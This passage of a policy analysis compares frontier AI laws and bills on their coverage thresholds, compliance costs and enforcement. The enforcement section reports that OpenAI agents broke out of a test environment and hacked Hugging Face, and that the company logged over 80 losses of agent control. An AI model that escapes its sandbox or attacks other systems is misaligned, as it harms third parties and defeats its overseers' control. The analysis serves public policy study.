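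| EU AI Act, stricter tier | In force | Presumed over 10^25 FLOP; others by designation | None | European Commission | Those of Epoch AI's 12 developers that offer their models in the EU |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed September 2024 | Over 10^26 operations costing over $100 million; some fine-tuned models | None | A state agency, from 2027 | Never applied |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Over 10^26 operations | Upper tier: over $500 million annual revenue | Legislature, with yearly official advice | Anthropic and xAI; very probably Google, Meta and OpenAI |
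| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 2027 | Over 10^26 operations | As in SB 53 | Legislature; an agency can write detailed rules | As for SB 53 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Enacted 2026 | Over 10^26 operations | As in SB 53 | Legislature | As for SB 53 |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | In force | At least 10^26 FLOP, with further conditions | None | Government, by decree | Unclear; few if any |
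| June 2026 executive order | In effect; voluntary | Capability, as judged by the NSA director | None | NSA director | Depends on designation |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, in committee | Over 10^26 operations | Two upper tiers, by revenue and spending | Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only | The same five, probably all in the top tier |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | "Very large" models | Over $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research spending | Not public | The same five |

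Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia meet the financial threshold for the upper tier in all of the American laws and bills. Each would enter that tier once it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and may already have done so.

### Building on another company's model

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count a developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 threshold, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by moving compute from pre-training to post-training. Neither text mentions the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU's explanatory passage counts.

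The wording is less clear when two companies each do part of the training. Suppose one company publishes an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and a start-up trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, and neither company has, so there could be a frontier model without a frontier developer. The U.S. House of Representatives bill instead covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and it counts the original run toward that quantity. This could be read to include the start-up, or even a student who fine-tunes a larger open-weight model for a few hundred dollars. The sponsors can hardly have meant to include the student, but the text gives a court little support for excluding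 them.

In the EU, the original model is already far above the threshold. The start-up would not become a provider, because it added only 22% of the original compute. It would become one if it added 4 × 10^25, or 44%.

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would reach further than the definition of a developer. Unless the Secretary of Commerce decided otherwise, an order against one model would extend to fine-tuned or compressed versions of it and to versions merged with another model. It would also extend to any later model trained in substantial part on the first model's outputs, which covers distillation. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted together with them. If an unconnected company had downloaded the weights a month before the order, it would be operating a model the order covers, but the order would not obviously bind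 it.

### Affiliates

Every American company test includes affiliates' figures, so Google DeepMind could not avoid the revenue threshold by having its products sold elsewhere in the Google group. SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person linked by control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The FRONTIER Act's definition omits direct control and covers only an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled through one, or is under common control through one. Read literally, that definition excludes a parent that owns its AI laboratory directly, so the parent's revenue would not count.

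This is almost certainly a drafting mistake, and adding the word "directly" would correct it. The mistake matters because Ball and Ramakrishnan rely on legal tools that depend on the statute's wording to stop companies from using subsidiaries to avoid regulation.

Because the state laws count a whole group's revenue, a bank or retailer with $20 billion in sales would enter the upper tier by training a single large model, however little of its business involved AI. Bommasani and colleagues described this problem with generic measures of size. The FRONTIER Act avoids it by also requiring AI spending, and Anthropic's framework avoids it by counting only revenue from AI.

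### Models that never leave the company

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define frontier developers based on training, so a company can qualify without releasing anything. Some duties still depend on release. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a model report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for something other than development or testing. A small developer that used its model only for its own research would never have to publish a report, but it would have to report a loss of control or a theft of the weights. A large developer would also have to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, as SB 53 already requires.

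The EU AI Act was written mainly for products, and its duties generally begin when a developer places a model on the EU market. An explanatory passage excludes some purely internal uses but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the duties. It is doubtful whether that could cover a model that an American company uses only in its own offices in California. If companies increasingly keep their best systems for their own research, the EU Act could cover fewer of them than the laws with higher compute thresholds, even though its own threshold is the lowest.

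Each law also covers only certain kinds of harm. The June federal draft did not require the deaths or damage to come from a "single incident", but the July bill and the state laws do. A model that materially helped 60 poisoners kill one person each would therefore not meet the definition of catastrophic risk. Nor would a model that only repeated information already available from a source other than a foundation model.

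### Companies between the tiers

Three invented companies show how much the company tests differ. Each has trained one model with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP.

The first is a bank with $20 billion in annual revenue that has spent $300 million on AI over three years and sells no AI products. It is in the upper tier under SB 53 and the lowest tier under the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic's framework would exempt it.

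The second is a research laboratory that spends $2 billion a year and has no revenue. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both put it in their lowest tier, where it would need neither a safety framework nor an audit. Anthropic's framework would cover it, because its test requires either high revenue or high spending, while the House bill requires both. The nearest real example is Safe Superintelligence, which was founded in 2024 and planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligent system. Outsiders do not know how much compute it has used.

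The third has $200 million in annual revenue and spends $600 million a year on AI. SB 53 puts it in the lower tier and Anthropic's framework exempts it, but the FRONTIER Act counts it as a large developer, with three-year totals of $600 million in revenue and $1.8 billion in AI spending.

The laboratory is the most worrying of the three. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but a laboratory that can raise $2 billion a year from investors can afford an audit whatever its revenue. The sponsors could cover it by replacing "both" with "either" and raising the revenue threshold, or by dropping the revenue test.

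A developer that has trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP does not fall into any tier of these American laws and bills, whatever its revenue or spending. Of the jurisdictions discussed here, only the EU has binding rules for such a developer.

### Who can move the line

The European Commission can raise or lower its compute threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. So far it has left the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June federal draft gave a similar advisory role to the director of a Commerce Department centre for AI standards.

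Under the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, not just recommend changes, and would have to review them at least every two years. Only Congress could lower them. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes the power to raise them as a way to keep the bill aimed at developers whose activities present catastrophic risk.

The instructions to the Under Secretary fit poorly with that limit. The thresholds must include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude others, taking into account advances in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. An Under Secretary who found a dangerous model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to refuse any increase but could not lower the threshold to cover that model. The limit protects smaller developers from an official who wants to widen the law without a vote,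 and it keeps the number of supervised companies low. It therefore suits a law aimed at the leading developers better than one aimed at a fixed level of danger.

### How federal preemption would change who is covered

The part of the FRONTIER Act that displaces state law, known as federal preemption, would affect far more companies than the rest of the bill. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives text bars new state duties on outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. It defines a developer as any entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, unless the entity only deploys one, and sets no compute threshold or revenue test.

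A start-up with a dangerous model trained on 3 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore have no duties under the federal law, and no state could require it to report a catastrophic incident. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, set terms for their own purchases and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers. The few-actors argument supports exempting the many smaller developers from burdensome rules, but it gives no reason to forbid states from trying light ones, particularly while nobody knows how small a dangerous model can be.

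Section 9 of the introduced bill sets no end date for this bar, so it would last until Congress removed it. The June draft would have blocked state laws on the development of models for three years, and Keith reports that Fiefia was still attacking a three-year provision in December.

Trahan's revision would make the federal law a floor, displacing only state laws that protect less. A state law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would presumably count as more protective, since it would cover more developers. But a state law with a lower threshold and lighter duties would be stricter for some companies and weaker for others, and the outline leaves open who would decide whether it protects less. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also raises the question of who would decide.

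The Trump administration has tried to reach a similar result without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that treats some of them as preempted. Neither action has changed the definitions in SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. Unless a court or Congress intervenes, those three laws will determine which American companies have binding duties as frontier developers in 2027.

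## What does it cost to regulate a handful of developers?

Safety frameworks, tests, reports and audits would probably cost a leading developer well under 1% of what it spends on AI. Governments would spend between a few million and about a hundred million dollars a year, depending on how much they ask officials to do. Delay could cost far more than either, because holding back a major model for a month may cost its developer more than several years of reports and audits. California's official estimates cover state spending and include very little about companies' costs, so most of the company figures below are illustrations.

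### What leading developers already did

A law costs a company only what it adds to the work the company would do anyway. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, told California legislators that the bill's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). A co-sponsor has reason to play down the cost, but the claim is at least partly true, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had safety frameworks before California required them. Belfield adds that developers already assess risks when they plan a frontier training run, so sharing the assessment with a government would add little work.

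| Part of the work | What leading developers already did | What a law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Several had published one | Regular reviews, and penalties for not following it |
| Evaluations | Tested for dangerous capabilities, sometimes with government help | Little under SB 53; more if officials set minimum tests |
| Reports | Published some test results with major releases | Fixed contents, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
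| Incident system | Handled incidents themselves | Reports to officials within a deadline |
| Security | Protected weights to a level they chose | A description of the measures; a much larger cost if the law sets a high standard |
| Outside audit | Some used outside testers | A yearly audit in Illinois |

The incident reporting system is the clearest addition. Illinois uses New York's 72-hour deadline rather than California's 15 days, and requires notice within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A company therefore needs staff who can recognise a reportable incident at any time of day. It can build one system around the shortest deadline and send the results to each state, so complying with three laws should cost much less than three times as much as complying with one. The laws also overlap on internal use. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*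 (2026), Illinois requires a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, which is also California's default.

Security could become the most expensive item. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached it. A company can comply with today's American laws by describing whatever protection it has. A law requiring protection against foreign intelligence agencies might force a company to rebuild parts of its data centres and restrict what its own researchers can do. Some of that spending would be in the company's own interest, since its model weights are among its most valuable property.

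Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model plus five years. The June 2026 federal draft would have required an audit every six months, plus extra audits whenever requested by the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The six companies that signed the White House accord have since promised to hire outside auditors. If they keep that promise, an audit law would cost them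 less than it would have a year earlier.

A legal duty to do what a company already does costs it almost nothing, but makes nobody safer unless the company would later have stopped. If competition tempts a developer to cut its testing short, the law starts to work and starts to cost the developer money at the same time. Supporters who argue that a law will cost only some paperwork, because companies already do most of what it requires, therefore can't also claim that it will greatly change how companies behave.

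### An illustrative bill for one company

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) estimates costs for the Department of Justice, the courts and other public bodies. It does not estimate companies' costs, although the version of the bill it analysed still required yearly outside audits from 2030. The Senate's analysis of the final bill repeats these estimates.

Any estimate of the cost to companies would deserve some suspicion. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, suggests that AI laws could cost billions of dollars across the economy, but calls compliance-cost estimates "notoriously unreliable".

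As a rough estimate, regulation might cost a leading developer $20 million a year. This assumes the company hires 25 extra people at $500,000 each, including overheads, for $12.5 million. It also assumes two outside reviews, each taking ten specialists three months at the same rate, for a combined $2.5 million, and another $5 million for secure records and computing for extra tests. The added cost is smaller if the company already employs some of the 25 people.

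Anthropic's spending of nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 averages about $108 million a day, so a $20 million compliance bill would equal less than five hours of spending. The same bill would be 0.04% of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026, or 0.08% of its spending on research and training compute if that is only half the total, as in 2025. Compliance would have to cost $500 million a year to reach 1% of OpenAI's total. Belfield's claim that compliance would be a small fraction of development costs therefore seems right for the leading companies, even if the $20 million estimate is ten times too low.

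Companies might also spend less than $20 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and a developer that thought only about money would not spend $20 million to avoid a single such fine. Its actual spending may depend more on its reputation and on whether it fears a stricter law.

### Fixed costs and the firm just below the line

Much of the work of complying with regulation costs about the same whatever the size of the company. A small developer needs nearly as many lawyers to read the statute as a large one, and testing whether a model can help someone build biological weapons takes the same experts whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.2% of a $10 billion research budget, 2% of a $1 billion budget, and all of a $20 million budget.

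The best economic reason for exempting small developers from the heavier duties is that the total cost stays low when few companies have to pay. If ten companies each pay $20 million a year, the total is $200 million. If ten thousand had to pay, the total would in theory be $200 billion, but most of them would give up building models. This reasoning doesn't extend to cheap duties, such as reporting a serious incident on a short form, which a small firm could do without hiring anyone.

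An exemption can discourage companies from growing just past its threshold, such as SB 53's revenue line of $500 million. Suppose that crossing the line adds $20 million a year in costs, and that a company keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue. It would need another $100 million in revenue to cover the new costs, so it would make more profit with revenue of $500 million than with $590 million.

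The incentive to stay below the revenue threshold hardly matters to a company that doubles its revenue every year, because it grows from $500 million to $600 million in about three months. A slower-growing company has a better reason to stay small or to book its sales differently. It would also have a modest cost advantage over a rival just above the threshold. That advantage might be acceptable if it keeps the market open to newcomers, but the smaller company's models may be just as dangerous.

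Legislators can make the jump smaller. SB 53's lower tier does this to some extent by applying some of the duties to developers below the revenue threshold. Fees that rise with revenue avoid a jump. A proposed California ballot initiative, for example, would charge frontier companies up to 0.5% of the revenue they earn in the state. A company that earned $20 million there would pay up to $100,000, and one that earned $2 billion would pay up to $10 million.

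### What governments would spend

California's budget gives the most detailed public figures for a law already in force. For 2026–27, the governor proposed two positions and $618,000 for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports and risk summaries, and eight positions and $2.2 million for the Department of Justice, which enforces the law. Both requests appear in the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), where committee staff recommended deferring a decision on them.

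The requests for SB 53 total ten positions and about $2.8 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, although it also says that no current model meets the compute threshold, which conflicts with Epoch AI's estimates. With five to eight companies covered, California would have between one and two officials per company and spend roughly $350,000 to $560,000 per company.

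The total is about 40% higher than the $2 million a year that legislators saw before they voted. That estimate was for an earlier text, which had the attorney general receiving the incident reports. The legislature gave that job to the emergency office in late amendments, too late for the analysis to include the office's costs. The Justice Department still asked for eight posts, perhaps because it had always expected enforcement to take up most of the staff's time. The original estimate described the staff as attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, with money for outside consultants. Such a team can check whether a company has published what it should, but would probably need help to judge whether a model is safe.

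The Assembly's analysis of SB 53 also includes $2.5 million for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. This is part of the bill's total cost, but it is unrelated to supervising frontier developers.

Supervision costs more when it requires official approval. The ballot initiative would create a seven-member commission, with staff, to certify each frontier company every year, review planned increases in AI capability, investigate companies and issue emergency orders. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) and the state's Department of Finance expected this to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, at least seven times the amount requested for SB 53. They warned that the cost would depend on how many companies the commission regulated and how it used its powers. The state might first lend up to $10 million, but fees and penalties would generally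 cover the cost.

The largest proposal is the June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports the $300 million total and notes that CAISI already works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Divided among the five leading US developers, the money would be $20 million per company per year, about as much as the illustrative company spends on its own compliance.

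That comparison overstates the cost of supervision, because the draft also gave CAISI many other jobs, from assessing foreign AI systems to finding ways to detect synthetic content. The authorisation would also only have permitted the spending, and Congress would still have had to appropriate the money each year. But $100 million would be enough for serious technical work. In the earlier example, reviewing ten developers' models took 50 specialists, who at $500,000 each would cost $25 million, a quarter of the annual budget. The draft would also have removed the 15-person limit on technical experts that CAISI's parent agency can appoint under a special hiring power.

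Taxpayers might not pay much of this. The June draft would have let CAISI recover its costs through fees on large developers and the organisations that audit them. New York has chosen something similar for the RAISE Act. According to the article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and large developers will share the cost of running the office. Such fees are practical when the companies are few and rich. However, the same money can then appear both as government spending and as a cost to companies, so anyone estimating the total has to count it only once.

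### The cost of delay

Paperwork need not delay a release. The June draft would have let a developer publish its model report on the day the model came out, and SB 53 gives no official the power to make a company wait. Licensing, compulsory testing before release and emergency orders can cause delays. The California initiative would let its commission delay an increase in capability in limited circumstances, and an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could initially stop a model for 45 days.

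Suppose a new model would bring its developer an extra $200 million in profit each month. A 30-day wait would cost the company ten times its annual compliance bill. If five companies each released two models a year and waited a month every time, together they would lose $2 billion a year. The companies could reduce that loss by starting the review before training ended, and regulators could reduce it by promising a quick answer.

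When a review delays a model's release, the developer can lose more than society does. If customers switch to a rival during the wait, the rival gains much of what the developer loses. If they keep using the older model, they lose only the improvement. A month's delay to a slightly better chatbot therefore matters little to anyone but its developer, but the same delay to a model that speeds up medical research could be a large loss to society, even if nobody can measure it at the time. A delay can also save money when reviewers find a fault that would have been expensive to fix after release.

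Stopping a training run has a different cost, because expensive chips may stand idle. The chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion, or $15 million to $29 million a month over a working life of four years. The $35 billion data centre at New Carlisle costs nearly $600 million a month over five years. A developer could avoid most of this loss by using the chips to serve customers or train another model, unless the order to stop covered all of its work.

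The cost of emergency powers depends mainly on how often officials make mistakes. Under the same assumptions, wrongly stopping one company's model for 45 days once every ten years would cost the company $300 million, or an average of $30 million a year. A justified stop would cost the company just as much but could prevent far greater harm.

Strict rules might also discourage research or drive it elsewhere. The California Legislative Analyst's Office says companies could change their research, development or investment decisions in response to the proposed commission. Those changes would affect the state's tax revenue, but the office calls the outcome uncertain. The initiative would apply only to companies that do substantial AI research in California, so a company could escape it by moving its researchers to another state. A national law would be harder to avoid that way.

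The lighter kind of regime would cost roughly $230 million a year: $100 million for compliance by five companies, $100 million for federal supervision and $30 million for mistaken orders. If a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in damage, the regime would pay for itself by reducing the yearly chance of one by about 0.023 percentage points. If it would cause only $1 billion in damage, the threshold in recent US bills, the reduction would have to be 23 percentage points, which no plausible law could achieve. Compulsory month-long waits would raise the annual cost to more than $2.2 billion and make the reduction needed in each case nearly ten times as large. The cost is therefore easy to justify if the rules even slightly reduce the chance of a very large disaster, but hard to justify if they prevent only the smallest disasters that meet the definition.

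### The $600 billion estimate

A much larger figure comes from the debate over state laws, where the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) says that preempting state AI regulation would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. CCIA represents technology companies and opposed SB 53. S&P Global (2025) describes the figure as the saving from a ten-year pause on state and local AI rules, like the one the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove from a bill in July 2025.

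CCIA expects only $39 billion of the $600 billion saving to come from cheaper procurement, as federal contractors become more productive. The other $561 billion is tax revenue from extra economic growth, which CCIA expects because it argues that differing state laws slow the adoption of AI. If federal taxes take about 17% of national income, the estimate implies roughly $3.3 trillion in additional output over the decade. Most of the $600 billion therefore depends on a forecast of economic growth, and none of it measures what any company spends to comply with a law.

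Frontier rules are also a small part of what CCIA wants to preempt. It counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, most of them unrelated to catastrophic risk. SB 53 places no duties on a hospital or insurer that adopts a chatbot. It could slow adoption only indirectly, by delaying new models or raising their prices, and an extra $20 million a year would barely affect the prices of a company that spends billions.

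The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, which Broadband Breakfast notes are CCIA's own. In another version, Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, puts the procurement saving at $65 billion and the extra tax revenue at up to $204 billion, for a total of up to $269 billion. The procurement saving is two thirds higher than in the $600 billion version, and the extra tax revenue is less than half as large.

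Even if the larger figure were right, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would not deliver most of it, because states could still regulate how hospitals, insurers and other businesses use AI.

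## Can governments supervise a few powerful companies in practice?

Governments can find and question the leading AI developers without much difficulty, but still depend on those companies for most of what they know about the models. No company appears to have paid a penalty under a frontier AI law so far. The enforcement record is short because California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and the European Commission could not enforce its rules until August.

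### How a small number of companies helps and hinders

An official who supervises five companies can get to know each one's research, security and management, and compare the companies. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a standing federal team to do this, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

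Evasion is also easy to spot when a few well-known companies each release a few major models a year. In February 2026, within a week of the release of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group had compared the release with OpenAI's published safety framework, a check nobody could carry out on ten thousand developers.

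But these companies know far more about their models than any official does. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when the company's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI had told the state attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them. The complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, describes the company's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

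*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times. No court has ruled on the dispute. Even by OpenAI's account, the state learned about the 80 incidents from the company it was investigating.

Large companies have political influence too. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. This investment helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. If the industry were made up of ten thousand small firms, no single firm could hurt the state as much by leaving. California sued OpenAI anyway, so this kind of influence has limits.

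### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises instead of the public. Even without bribery, officials may adopt an industry's view of a problem because the industry supplies their information, draft rules or next jobs. When Marcus warned the Senate about capture in 2023, he meant burdensome rules that keep out small competitors, but capture can also produce rules too weak to change what anyone does.

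Job moves from government to developers are a particular risk in AI because few people can evaluate a frontier model, and the government and the developers both want to hire them. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, whom a Bloomberg headline called a US AI adviser, joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page. One appointment is not evidence of capture, and since Christiano's background is in AI safety, he may well make the company more careful. The concern is that officials who hope to work for a developer have a reason not to antagonise it. ARI would restrict such moves and rotate examiners between companies. But strict limits would also put some of the few qualified people off government work.

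Regulators will find it harder to avoid relying on developers' own tests. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that under the company's framework this rating required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had found no such ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability, so it relied on indirect ones.

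OpenAI had therefore written the rule, interpreted it and run the tests that showed compliance. Its interpretation may be correct, but a regulator without technical staff would struggle to check it.

Outside auditors can help only if they are independent of the companies. ARI would have developers pay audit fees into a fund run by the regulator, and would cap the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from any one developer. With so few developers, that cap can't be very low. An auditor that works only for the five leading US developers must get at least 20% of its revenue from at least one of them, so losing that client would still hurt it. Once there are enough auditors, ARI would also have two examiners assess each developer in each area of risk, and have any marked differences between their findings investigated. That could expose an auditor who had gone easy on a client.

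### When companies help write the rules

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, and Anthropic has also drafted a bill. A company that drafts a law can offer concessions on some points and protect itself on others. Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. According to Baker Botts, it would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic chose to combine these provisions, though both might be good policy.

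AI companies also supported SB 813, a California bill that would have private organisations check the safety of AI models under state supervision. An early version offered certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. This would clearly have benefited them, but they would have had to submit to outside checks to get it.

A company may back a strict rule because it already complies, wants competitors to bear the same costs, or prefers one national law to several state laws, so its support does not show that the rule is weak. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security. Such monitoring would address the failure that occurred in the Hugging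 Face hack a month earlier.

A company's opposition is an equally unreliable guide. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said that companies' concerns about a law show it is "actually doing something", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). But a company might also oppose a law because it is badly designed. It makes more sense to compare a proposal with existing law and with the alternatives. Anthropic's draft, for example, is stronger than SB 53 on outside evaluation and weaker than the FRONTIER Act on halting a model.

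Legislators can also get expertise elsewhere. Senator Scott Wiener based SB 53's transparency rules on recommendations from the governor's expert group, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The industry still influenced the result. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill became weaker after technology companies lobbied against it, and the final version no longer required outside audits. ARI wants developers to contribute to safety standards because they have the deepest technical expertise, but it wants a regulator to set the standards.

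### European enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with €30 billion in revenue, 3% is €900 million, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

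The AI Office has also been building its own expertise. It was adding 38 staff as enforcement began, according to an Associated Press report in KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, and the Commission can interview company employees during investigations. It can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. These channels give officials information that doesn't come from a developer's management.

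In late August the AI Office sent its first formal information requests, in two groups. The first asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Its recipients, whom the Commission has not named, included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The Commission was still reviewing replies on 11 October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which notes that Chinese companies were among the recipients and that a request does not establish a violation. Arab48 reports that more than 30 companies replied about safety, but Mondaq's more detailed account links that number to training data and copyright.

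The Commission used its new powers within a month, which suggests that it already knew whom to ask. The accuracy of the answers is less certain. A company can face a fine for a misleading reply, but only if officials discover the problem. To rely less on developers' claims, the Commission is building its own secure test environments and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

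### SB 53 in its first year

The public does not yet know how many critical safety incidents developers have reported to California's Office of Emergency Services under SB 53.

The state said that the Hugging Face hack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition probably explains why. A loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law covered the right company but not its agents' attack on another business, even though hundreds of them took part, so a shorter reporting deadline would have made no difference.

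In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation against OpenAI, saying the company had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny any investigation of the February complaint, so outsiders can't tell whether officials rejected it, are still examining it or never took it up.

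When California did sue OpenAI, it used older, more general laws. It sued for public nuisance and for unfair competition, which includes misleading the public about safety. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from unlawful conduct.

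The case may matter more for the information and changes it produces than for any penalty. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor interviewed by Myrow, thinks a judge could order better monitoring of agents and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. If the parties settle early, the public may never see that evidence.

Other governments besides California's have acted. Fifteen states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida asked a court to stop the company's frontier work unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation. This overlap duplicates work for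 the companies, but it also makes capture harder than it would be with a single federal regulator, because a developer would have to win over many officials instead of one.

### New York's preparations

New York has set up more oversight for its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, than California did for SB 53. DIGIT, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, will receive quarterly risk summaries and publish annual reports. The department has experience supervising banks and insurers but not testing AI models, so a new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate AI systems independently and help DIGIT review safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, so its independence will depend partly on who the donors are.

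A registration portal is already open, and the state attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These amounts are small for a leading developer, so the law will rely heavily on publicity.

One provision addresses the shortage of information. Anyone may report a suspected critical incident to DIGIT, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), so a hacked company could alert the state before the developer realised that its model was responsible.

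### How quickly companies disclosed incidents

AI companies have often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The table lists the time a company took to notice an incident separately from the time it took to tell others.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told others |
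|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 21 July, publicly |
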